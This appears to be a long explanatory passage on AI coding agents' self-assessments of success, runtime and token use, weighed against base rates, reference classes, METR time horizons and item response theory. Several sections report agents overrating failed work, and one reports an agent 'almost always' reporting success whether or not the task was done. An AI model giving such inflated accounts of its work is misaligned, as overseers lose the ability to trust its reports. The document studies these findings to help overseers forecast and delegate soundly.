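In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave 1,140 short Python problems to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. They asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each problem, and separately had it try. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the problem before giving its estimate. All the models expected to solve more problems than they did. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

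The SWE-bench Pro tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used are much longer. The average fix changes 107 lines of code across four files, and a run can last about 15 minutes. After reading the finished patches, GPT-5.2-Codex gave them a 73% chance of being correct on average, but only 35% were. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded on 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded on 27%. Before starting work, Gemini gave estimates that averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between tasks.

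Agents overrated failed attempts more often than they underrated successful ones. Across all the models and ways of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%. An overseer who rejected every patch rated below 30% would lose about one good patch in nine, but one who accepted every patch rated 70% or higher would let through most of the bad ones.

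To test whether models overrate patches because they prefer their own work, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. All four averages were too high, so an overseer can't remove the overestimation just by asking a different company's model.

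### Telling successes from failures

The AUROC figures from the same 100 tasks are low. The 95% confidence intervals, where Kaddour and colleagues give them, are in brackets.

| When the agent gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| After the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
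| After the work, told to find bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Only one of these intervals lies entirely above 0.5, the AUROC expected from random guessing. The results are compatible with the agents' estimates being either uninformative or quite useful. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so estimating an AUROC to within 0.05 would take roughly 600 tasks.

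For all three models, estimates made before work began were slightly better at separating successes from failures than ordinary reviews of the finished patch. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the pattern is surprising because the reviewer has more information. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before work began, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success and warned that the exact name of a setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. A reviewer found the patch's logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

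Barkan and colleagues used far more problems, and most of their models did better than chance. They had no human results on the same problems, so they cite research by Trent Cash and co-authors on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which models were typically at least as good as people at telling which answers they would get right.

A model may give a more useful self-report when asked for something other than a probability. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared several kinds of self-assessment across 12 models and 38 tasks. The models' ratings of their own ability, and of the effort a task would take, predicted correct answers better than their stated confidence did, especially on harder tasks. An overseer would have to use past outcomes to convert an effort rating into a probability.

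### Good rankings that go to waste

Barkan and colleagues' second experiment shows how a model can rank tasks better than chance and still make poor decisions. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for solving a coding problem and costing $1 for failing. The model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and could see how its earlier contracts turned out. The researchers chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them.

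The base rate of 50% is useless for this decision, since a model earns nothing on average whether it accepts every contract or declines every one. If it accepts a share A of the problems it can solve and a share B of those it can't, its average profit per contract, in dollars, is

½(A − B)

Suppose an overconfident model accepts 95% of the problems it can solve and 90% of those it can't, and earns 2.5 cents per contract. If it became more cautious and accepted 60% and 40% of them, respectively, it would earn 10 cents per contract, even if it ranked the problems no better than before.

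By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although its AUROC had not improved. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates after failing, and its profits stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned the most from failure. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, so more capable models did not always learn better.

No model fully corrected its estimates. After eight contracts, all still put their average chance of success above 50%. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates. Because the models were risk-averse, a modest fall in confidence could make them decline many more contracts.

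An overseer could get much of this benefit without waiting for the agent to learn. If she knows that an agent can do about half the tasks on her list, she can delegate the half with the highest estimates and ignore their absolute values. This works only if the agent ranks tasks better than chance, which is uncertain from Kaddour and colleagues' data.

### Estimates during the work

When Kaddour and colleagues had agents judge partly finished runs, the agents' confidence fell as the work went on. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% halfway through and 17% three-quarters of the way through. GPT's average fell from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%.

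But the estimates fell in successful runs too. Throughout the work, average confidence in runs that would succeed stayed within five percentage points of the average in runs that would fail. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones. By the halfway point, its ECE had improved from 0.31 to 0.19, but only because its average confidence had fallen toward its success rate of 27%. Its AUROC at that point was 0.52. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it completed only 22 tasks.

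In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 longer software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier relative of SWE-bench Pro. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated their chance of success after each call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, while only GPT-4o became much less so. Four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after finishing than after their first step. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others.

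The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the work and later fell below its starting level. The models quickly became confident on tasks they would complete, then slowly became confident on tasks they would fail. An overseer of such a model might learn more from an estimate a few steps in than from one near the end. Several Sonnet models improved again when Barkan and colleagues asked them to reflect on the answer they had submitted.

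In one experiment Claude models became more confident during the work, and in the other a Claude model became less confident. The experiments used different models and tasks, and they also questioned different agents. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent that read the working agent's log. An overseer who changes how she asks for estimates therefore shouldn't reuse a correction fitted to the old method.

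A lack of feedback may explain some of the misplaced confidence. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on the kind of software companies use to manage stock and orders. The software returned an error when the agent used a wrong field name, but not when it broke a company policy. In one case, the agent wrongly assumed that damaged LED boards had to go in a fridge and wrote working code on that basis. It almost always reported success, whether or not it had done the task correctly. An overseer should be especially wary of self-reports when the agent can't see the kind of failure she cares about.

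### Asking the agent to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. One patch, which ultimately failed, was meant to make a library catalogue return a missing identifier. An ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible change and gave it an 85% chance of success. An agent told to find bugs noticed that another part of the code would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

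The instruction reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. When most patches fail, anything that lowers the estimates will improve calibration, so the researchers checked whether the estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones.

The instruction to look for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by 12 percentage points on failed attempts and 11 on successful ones. An overseer could make nearly the same correction by subtracting a fixed amount from GPT's original estimates, without paying twice as much. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. These gaps suggest that looking for bugs gave both models some information about which attempts had failed, but either gap could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and p = 0.09 for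 Claude).

The instruction to look for bugs also made different models agree less often. When asked the ordinary question before starting work, all three models gave estimates on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. When told to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. If an overseer polls models from three companies and they all agree, the agreement may simply reflect shared optimism.

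### What a constant forecast would have scored

Kaddour and colleagues report Brier scores but don't compare them with the base rate. The formula for a constant forecast makes the comparison easy.

| Forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, before the work | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Agent, after the work | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Agent, told to find bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
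| Constant at the true success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Largest error at which a constant still ties with the agent's best score | 29 points | 58 points | 25 points |

Lower scores are better, so the constant beats every self-report from every model. The last row comes from solving the constant-forecast formula for the error in the base rate:

|q − p| = √(best self-report score − p(1 − p))

For GPT, this is √(0.31 − 0.2275), or about 0.29. An overseer who believed GPT completed 60% of such tasks, when it completed 35%, would still have scored better than GPT's most careful self-report.

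The comparison favours the constant forecast because it uses success rates from the same 100 tasks, which nobody could have known in advance. But a rough estimate would have been enough. Kaddour and colleagues note that frontier models complete 23–44% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, and a constant forecast at either end of that range would have beaten all three models. Even always forecasting 50%, which requires no knowledge of the tasks or models, would have scored 0.25, much better than Gemini and slightly better than Claude.

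An agent's estimates can help rank tasks by how likely it is to complete them, which a constant estimate can't do. In the ALFWorld experiments of *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the untrained agent's early estimates scored worse than a constant would have, yet the agent completed 56% of the quarter of tasks it was most confident about, compared with 20% of all tasks.

### Why recalibration removed the error but added no knowledge

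Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling to correct the estimates GPT gave after doing the work. Platt scaling fits the same two numbers, a and b, as the logit formula for adjusting self-reports. This kind of regression always makes the average forecast equal the success rate on the data used to fit it, so GPT's average drops from 73% to 35%. GPT gave nearly the same estimates for good and bad patches, so b must be small, and most of the corrected forecasts end up close to 35%.

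About 35% of the tasks in such a group succeed, so the forecasts nearly match the outcomes, which is why the ECE fell to 0.01. But the corrected forecasts stay close to the base rate and keep GPT's original ranking of the tasks.

The formula for the best straight-line correction, p(1 − p)(1 − r²), shows roughly how much that ranking could improve predictions. If the estimates for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, GPT's AUROC of 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13 with the outcome. This correction would then lower the Brier score only from the base rate's 0.228 to about 0.223. Claude's estimates before the work had an AUROC of 0.64, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 and would lower the score from 0.197 to about 0.188. The agents' knowledge of the particular task would therefore reduce the Brier score by 2–5%, but the intervals are wide, and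 the true gain could be zero or several times larger.

### Confidence against the length of the run

Agents' estimates look better in some other settings, but a simpler signal sometimes explains why. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had GPT-5.1 state its confidence at every step of online shopping tasks (WebShop), household chores (ALFWorld) and jobs on simulated websites (REAL). He tried three prompts on 100 tasks from each set. One of his scores for a run multiplied together the confidence from all its steps. He compared this with a score that ignored confidence and rated shorter runs as more likely to have succeeded.

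| AUROC, range over three prompts | Combined confidence | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.90–0.96 | 0.96–0.99 |
| WebShop | 0.78–0.88 | 0.74–0.84 |
| REAL | 0.46–0.66 | 0.38–0.53 |

On ALFWorld, run length predicted success better than the combined confidence did under every prompt, and the combined confidence seemed predictive mainly because it reflected the number of steps. Matsnev replaced the stated confidence with random numbers and still got an AUROC of 0.92–0.94, because failed runs took more steps and multiplying more numbers tends to give a smaller result.

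Self-reports did better on WebShop. The combined confidence had a higher AUROC than length under all three prompts. In the best case, its Brier score was 0.143 without any recalibration, clearly better than the 0.193 that a constant forecast at GPT-5.1's completion rate of 26.1% would have scored. But the combined confidence beat the base rate in only two of the nine combinations of prompt and task set, and its win in the best case depends on how the estimates were combined.

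These figures also describe a slightly different quantity, because the confidence in Matsnev's main prompt refers to whether the chosen action will make progress, not whether the whole task will succeed. An agent could be rightly confident in each step and still run out of time.

The recorded runs in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* show a similar split between environments. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC of 0.79 on ALFWorld and 0.80 on WebShop. The agent's own confidence was close to chance on both before training on recorded runs. After training, its AUROC was 0.68 on ALFWorld, lower than the simple predictor's, and 0.85 on WebShop, higher than the simple predictor's.

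Run length can help an overseer decide when to stop a run, but not whether to delegate the task, because nobody knows the length until the run ends. If nearly all the successful runs in her log finished within 20 steps, a run that reaches step 40 is probably failing, whatever the agent says. A rule like this is an outside view that she can update during the run without asking the agent anything.

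Asking an agent how confident it is may make it less likely to succeed. Across five models and five task sets, the average success rate fell from 28.6% with Matsnev's simplest confidence prompt to 27.0% with his most elaborate one. He attributes the fall to the extra reasoning the longer prompt requires. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, but an overseer can avoid the risk by asking a separate copy of the model.

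### Agents' forecasts of their own runtime

Recent agents that overrate their chance of success still tend to overestimate their runtime, whereas human planners tend to underestimate theirs. The newest study of this, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), asked three agents how long they would take on 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs without a deadline. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too long for 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's for 66% and Claude Fable 5.1's for 63%.

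All three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median runtimes were 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average, for short and long tasks alike, so an overseer could correct them by dividing by three. A similar correction would help less with Astra and Fable. Their forecasts were only 1.3 to 1.4 times too long on average, but individual forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable.

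One possible reason is that models learn durations from text about people. Garikaparthi found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o predicted human-scale times for jobs that took them seconds, while two small open models tended to underestimate, with no reliable relation between forecast and runtime. But agents' forecasts do allow for their own speed, though not by enough. In an early part of Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's work, Fable 5 forecast that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would, and Sol forecast about three times as long.

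An agent can overestimate its runtime and still be overconfident about success, because runtime ends when the agent stops, even if its answer is wrong. For example, an agent might expect to spend 15 minutes on a correct solution but submit a faulty one after six. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier agents repeatedly predict how much more budget they would need to finish the task, and give a warning if they were unlikely to complete it. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks they were unlikely to complete. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between ability and budget awareness.

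Agents estimate elapsed time much better after a run, when they can read timestamps and other clues. With the timestamps in its log, Sol's estimates of how long it had worked were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the timestamps and other clues, the factor rose to 5.4. Agents may also rely on evidence such as test results and error messages to judge success, more than on any sense of how the work went. If so, giving agents better tests would improve their self-reports more than asking them better questions.

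### Agents that underrate their work

Claude Opus 5 is a partial exception to agents' general overconfidence. In preliminary runs on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program by studying how the original behaves, it usually underestimated its score, typically by more than ten percent. For example, it estimated 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol, asked for the same estimate, usually overrated itself, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to work that scored below 50%.

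A score is not a probability of success, and the models were asked for their estimates after the work, when the question "how well did you do?" may lead an agent to suspect that something went wrong. Opus 5 was also not reliably modest. On one very large program, both models guessed about 70% when their true scores were 7% and 14.5%. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every agent is too optimistic. An overseer who had learned to subtract 20 points from older models' estimates would have made Opus 5's less accurate by doing the same.

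### The test that is missing

There seems to be no published test that directly compares agents' estimates of success with reference-class forecasts. The newest models in these studies, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, forecast only their runtime. The success estimates come from models that their developers have since replaced.

The closest direct comparison is about predicting token use (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for). In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) collected 11,712 runs by six models and compared the agent's own prediction with the median of past runs by the same model on the same set of tasks. In the four cases they report in detail, the agent's average error was 6% to 18% smaller than the median's. These averages mix forecasts for whole tasks with forecasts for single calls to the model, so they don't show how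 well the agent predicted token use before starting a task.

The agents were again overconfident. On tasks that the researchers ran many times, the ranges agents gave at the start should have contained the true figure 90% of the time but contained it only 53% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues also built a statistical predictor that learned from past runs and updated as each task progressed. At the start of a task, it was on average about 2% worse than the best alternative, with the agent's own prediction among the alternatives. Once the agent had completed some calls, the predictor's errors were 28% smaller than those of the best alternative. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, its average error at that stage was 80,000 tokens, compared with 126,000 for the agent's own predictions. In this study, data from past runs was most useful when the predictor could combine it with information about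 the current run.

A similar test for success would not be hard to run. Researchers could sort a few hundred tasks by type and length, use the earlier ones to calculate a base rate for each group, and ask the agent to estimate its chance of success before each later one. They could then score the estimates, the base rates and a fitted combination of the two on the later tasks. If the combination did no better than the base rates, the agent's estimates would have added nothing to what the overseer could already look up.

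## Which past tasks count as similar

Before an overseer can look up a base rate, she has to decide which past tasks to count. A task can belong to many classes, and an agent's success rate may differ a lot between them.

### One task, several base rates

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. John Venn raised it in 1866, Hans Reichenbach took it up in the twentieth century, and Alan Hájek gave it a modern treatment in 2007. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, adapt their definition from Hájek. A case belongs to two classes, A and B, neither of which contains the other, and

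P(success | A) ≠ P(success | B)

If class B lay entirely inside class A, the forecaster could use B's rate, provided B had enough cases. When the classes only partly overlap, she would want the rate for cases in both, but there may be none on record.

Roth and Tolbert illustrate this with a rodeo that has 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid. Ten spectators are Boy Scouts, and nine of them paid. Three are Canadians, and two of them paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if one counts him as a spectator, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian. (Taken literally, the numbers give Alfred away. With only ten payers in total, at least one of the nine paying Scouts must also be one of the two paying Canadians, and only Alfred is both. An overseer will rarely be so lucky.)

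An agent's base rate also depends on which past tasks count as similar. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents on 250 tasks that involved finding and repairing security flaws in real software. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67% of its attempts overall, 75% of those on C and C++ code, and 58% of those on flaws in how a program handles requests and decides what to trust. An engineer who suspects a flaw of that last kind in a C++ program could defend using any of the three figures. The benchmark has only 18 tasks with such flaws across all languages, so the overlap with C and C++ code is too small to settle which figure to use.

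Sometimes the choice of reference class hardly matters. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter of notes for a forecasting course, estimates the chance that Joe Biden would still be president on 1 November 2024. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which gives 84%. Leaving out the five presidents who had left office by the same point in their term gives 92%, and death rates for men of Biden's age give 85%. An overseer who gets figures this close from several classes can stop there, because she would probably make the same decision with any of them. With figures as far apart as 58% and 75%, her decision might depend on which class she used.

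### What people mean by "outside view"

The phrase "the outside view" obscures the choice of reference class because it implies that there is only one such view. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, objected to the phrase more broadly. He had heard people use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias by feel, and dismissing an idea because it sounded strange. He estimated that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He thought the good evidence for reference-class forecasting was lending credibility to methods that nobody had tested in the same way, and he recommended that people permanently drop the phrase and name the method instead.

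One reviewer on LessWrong replied that the distinction between inside and outside views had often improved their own forecasts. The reviewer pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and nobody proposes to drop those words. The reviewer would only ask people to think about what they mean by the phrase. Kokotajlo called this milder advice sensible but stood by the original advice. Another reader kept both terms because they mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms.

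Following the stricter advice takes an overseer little extra effort. "The agent completed 12 of its last 20 bug fixes in this repository" is only a few words longer than "the outside view is 60%", and a colleague can check both the class of tasks and the count.

Kokotajlo also credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI, with saying that a reference class should have more cases and a closer fit than an analogy. Under Yudkowsky's test, the new case should differ from the past cases no more than they differ from one another. An agent's record on 50 small bugs in web applications would fail this test if the new task were to redesign a database.

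### Narrow classes and broad ones

A class of past tasks that closely matches the new task usually has few cases in it. Roth and Tolbert describe an insurer that wants to know the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. If the insurer counts only people identical to Alice in every way, it will find nobody. It can relax that requirement in many ways, each of which gives its own death rate.

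Suppose an overseer measures a success rate on n past tasks of exactly the right kind, whose true rate is p. A broad class may have so many tasks that chance hardly affects its rate, q, but q will differ from p. The narrow class gives the better expected Brier score only if q is off by more than the standard error of the narrow rate:

|q − p| > √(p(1 − p)/n)

When the true success rate p is 50%, the standard error of the observed rate is 25 percentage points for 4 tasks, 10 points for 25 tasks and 5 points for 100. An overseer who has only four close matches should therefore prefer almost any large class of roughly similar tasks.

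She can usually do better by pooling the two. Let s be the number of successes among the n close matches, q the rate in the broad class, and m the number of cases that the broad rate should count for. Then

pooled rate = (s + mq) / (n + m)

Suppose an agent has completed 3 of 4 closely matching tasks and 40% of tasks in a broader class. If the overseer gives the broad rate the weight of 10 cases, the pooled rate is (3 + 4)/(4 + 10), or 50%. If the agent later has 30 completions in 40 close matches in total, the pooled rate rises to 34/50, or 68%, and the broad rate has much less influence.

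The right weight depends on how much narrow classes differ from one another. Under the usual statistical model for success rates (a beta distribution),

m = q(1 − q)/v − 1

where v is the variance of the true rates among the narrow classes. A weight of 10 assumes that these rates typically differ from 40% by about 15 points. If they differed by only 5 points, m would be 95 and the pooled rate 41%. If they differed by 25 points, m would be about 3 and the pooled rate 60%. An overseer with records for many kinds of task can estimate v, after allowing for the part of the variation that comes from chance.

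Laplace's rule of succession, (s + 1)/(n + 2), is a special case in which the broad rate is 50% and is weighted as two cases. It would give this agent 67%. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* points out that the rule would have given George Washington a 50% chance of resigning, and suggests taking the starting rate from a broader class instead.

People can choose a reference class that gives the answer they want. The same notes describe an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. Its reference class was candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president", none of whom had ever won. An engineer who is keen to delegate a task can make the opposite mistake by dismissing old failures as untypical, one after another, until the remaining record looks good. The notes recommend using the simplest classes available or averaging over many. Choosing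 the classes before looking at their success rates would also help.

### Letting the record settle disagreements

Roth and Tolbert accept that data cannot identify the right reference class for a single case. But they argue that the problem shrinks when a forecaster makes many forecasts and can check them, because two sets of forecasts that disagree widely cannot both match the outcomes.

Suppose an overseer has one set of forecasts based on programming language and another based on task length. She picks out the tasks where the language forecast is at least 10 points higher. Say there are 60, the language forecasts average 70%, the length forecasts average 45%, and the agent completed half. The language forecasts were 20 points too high on average, so she lowers each of them by 20 points, which improves their Brier score on those tasks by 0.2², or 0.04. She then looks for the next group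 on which the two sets disagree. Each correction to a sizeable group lowers a Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and a Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. By then the two sets of forecasts nearly agree on nearly all tasks.

A forecaster can apply the same correction to any class of tasks she cares about. Computer scientists call forecasts multicalibrated when their average matches the observed success rate in every class on a given list. They have proved that such forecasts always exist and can be found with a modest amount of data.

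However, "modest" here means about 34,000 data points, the figure Roth and Tolbert give for making two sets agree within 5 points on 95% of cases. That is practical for a hospital system or an insurer, but few overseers have checked that many agent runs. With a few hundred checked runs, an overseer can test only large groups and large disagreements.

### Task length as a reference class

An overseer can place tasks along a scale and fit a curve to the success rate, instead of sorting them into separate classes. The best-known example uses the time a task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, because agents are more reliable on shorter tasks.

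For most tasks, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, times them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. These people don't know the project beforehand. An overseer using the curve should therefore estimate how long a task would take a capable new hire, which may be much longer than it would take the overseer.

A technical note that METR published in March 2026 gives the formula. If t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and b is a slope that METR fits separately for each model, then

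P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The odds of success fall by the same proportion each time the task doubles in length. An overseer who knows the 50% and 80% horizons can work out the slope:

b = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour, so its slope was ln 4 / ln 12, or 0.56. On a 4-hour task, its predicted chance of success was

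1 / (1 + (4/12)^0.56) ≈ 65%

This is a base rate for a class of tasks with no clear boundary. The tasks closest to 4 hours long affect it most, but shorter and longer ones also affect the curve.

### How firm the curve is

METR's tasks, about 230 in all, range in length from one second to more than 20 hours. Its confidence intervals for the 50% horizon often extend by a factor of two in both directions. With the same slope, Opus 4.6 would have a 56% chance of completing the 4-hour task if its true horizon were 6 hours, and a 73% chance if it were 24 hours. In its note, METR identifies the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty.

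The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimate. Agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person seconds. The formula gives such failures almost no probability unless the slope is shallow, so a few of them can flatten the whole curve. When METR's researcher counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, which could only raise Opus 4.6's success rate, the curve became steeper. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

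Task lengths are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. Where nobody has completed a task, METR uses a researcher's estimate, and 80% of those fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated, which would make the 50% horizons of the strongest models too long. The note gauges this effect by adding extra noise to the lengths, recording how the horizons change, and extrapolating back to zero noise. It warns against relying on the exact results.

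Using a smaller set of tasks can also change the estimate. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, almost entirely because the model had scored high on a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

The formula converts each version of the horizons into forecasts:

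| Analysis of Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 1-hour task | 4-hour task | 12-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 h | 1 h | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h | 2 h | 88% | 68% | 43% |
| Corrected for noisy lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 83% | 62% | 41% |
| Corrected for noisy lengths, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 80% | 56% | 34% |

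The forecasts vary much less than the horizons. The 50% horizon differs by more than a factor of two between the first and last rows, while the forecast for the 4-hour task differs by nine points. Overseers who delegate tasks of moderate length can tolerate a lot of disagreement about an agent's horizon. They should be more careful near the top of the scale, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

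Her guess about the length may be a bigger problem. If she estimates that a task will take 4 hours and is off by a factor of four, it could be a 1-hour task with an 80% chance of success or a 16-hour task with a 46% chance.

METR's tests also support pooling data across models. METR compared several kinds of curve by fitting each one without a family of similar tasks, then predicting the results on that family. The most accurate kind used the same slope for all models, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information.

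### What an average hides

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half the tasks and never completes the others. GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, fell between these extremes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

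Suppose GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed third. The base rate for the class is then 50%, and predicting 50% for every task gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.5. A forecaster who knew which third each task belonged to would get a Brier score of 0.083 and an AUROC of 0.94. Human time, the feature that defines this class, barely helps tell the thirds apart, because all the tasks are of similar length. The real gap between the two forecasts may be a little smaller, since an agent with a 90% chance on a task would still succeed on all six attempts about half the time.

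Recent agents show a similar pattern. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave each agent four attempts at every task.

| Result over four attempts | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 132 tasks | 138 tasks |
| Mixed results | 66 tasks | 44 tasks |
| Never succeeded | 52 tasks | 68 tasks |

These counts are enough to estimate how much perfect knowledge of the tasks would improve a forecast. A forecaster who knew the agent's exact success rate on each task would have an expected Brier score equal to half the chance that two attempts at the same task end differently. For Opus 5.5, this is between 0.07 and 0.09, depending on how evenly the mixed results were split. Using its overall success rate as the forecast for every task gives a score of 0.22. Differences between tasks therefore account for 60–70% of the uncertainty that the base rate leaves, and the rest is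 chance in the individual attempt.

Sorting tasks into ordinary classes improves predictions very little. If half the tasks came from a class with a 75% success rate and half from one with a 58% rate, using each class's rate instead of the average of the two would improve the Brier score by only 0.007. To predict much better than that, an overseer needs evidence about the particular task, such as the agent's own estimate or other agents' results on it.

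### Giving each task its own difficulty

Item response theory, which exam designers use to score tests such as the SAT, replaces the class average with a separate difficulty for each question. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, agent i has an ability θᵢ and task j has a difficulty dⱼ, and

P(agent i succeeds on task j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − dⱼ))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 12% if it is two units lower. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of which agents completed which tasks. Completing tasks that most agents fail raises an agent's estimated ability, and a task that even strong agents fail gets a high difficulty.

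METR's curve has almost the same form. The logarithm of the agent's horizon stands for ability, the logarithm of the human time stands for difficulty, and the slope multiplies the difference between them. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas item response theory infers it from the agents' own results. If a task were quick for people but hard for every agent, METR's curve would predict far too high a success rate, while the Rasch model would rate the task as difficult.

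The basic model cannot forecast results on a task that no agent has tried. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) addressed this by predicting a task's difficulty from its description. They first estimated agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties from existing results. They then trained a linear formula to predict each difficulty from features of the task, including a language model's ratings of, for example, how much specialist knowledge the task required. For a new task, they put the predicted difficulty and the agent's estimated ability into the Rasch formula.

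They also split an agent's ability into two parts, one for the language model and one for its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. This let them forecast results for combinations of model and scaffold that nobody had tested, as long as both had appeared separately in the data.

They tried the method on four sets of coding tasks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, GSO (making programs faster), and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (working through a command line). Dashes mark combinations they did not test.

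| AUROC of each predictor | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks: agent's average success rate | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| New tasks: agent's ability and task features | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| New agents: other agents' success rate on the same task | 0.85 | – | – | 0.84 |
| New agents: other agents' results, plus model and scaffold | 0.93 | – | – | 0.92 |
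| New benchmark: model's average success rate | – | 0.57 | 0.64 | – |
| New benchmark: agent's ability and best task features | – | 0.70 | 0.74 | – |

Other agents' results on the same task were highly informative. An overseer will rarely have them for a one-off job, but she may have them for recurring work, such as updating the same software library each month. Even then, a single difficulty score per task doesn't capture differences in which tasks each agent can complete. In the CWE-bench results, Opus 5.5 completed 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and Astra completed 17 that Opus 5.5 never did.

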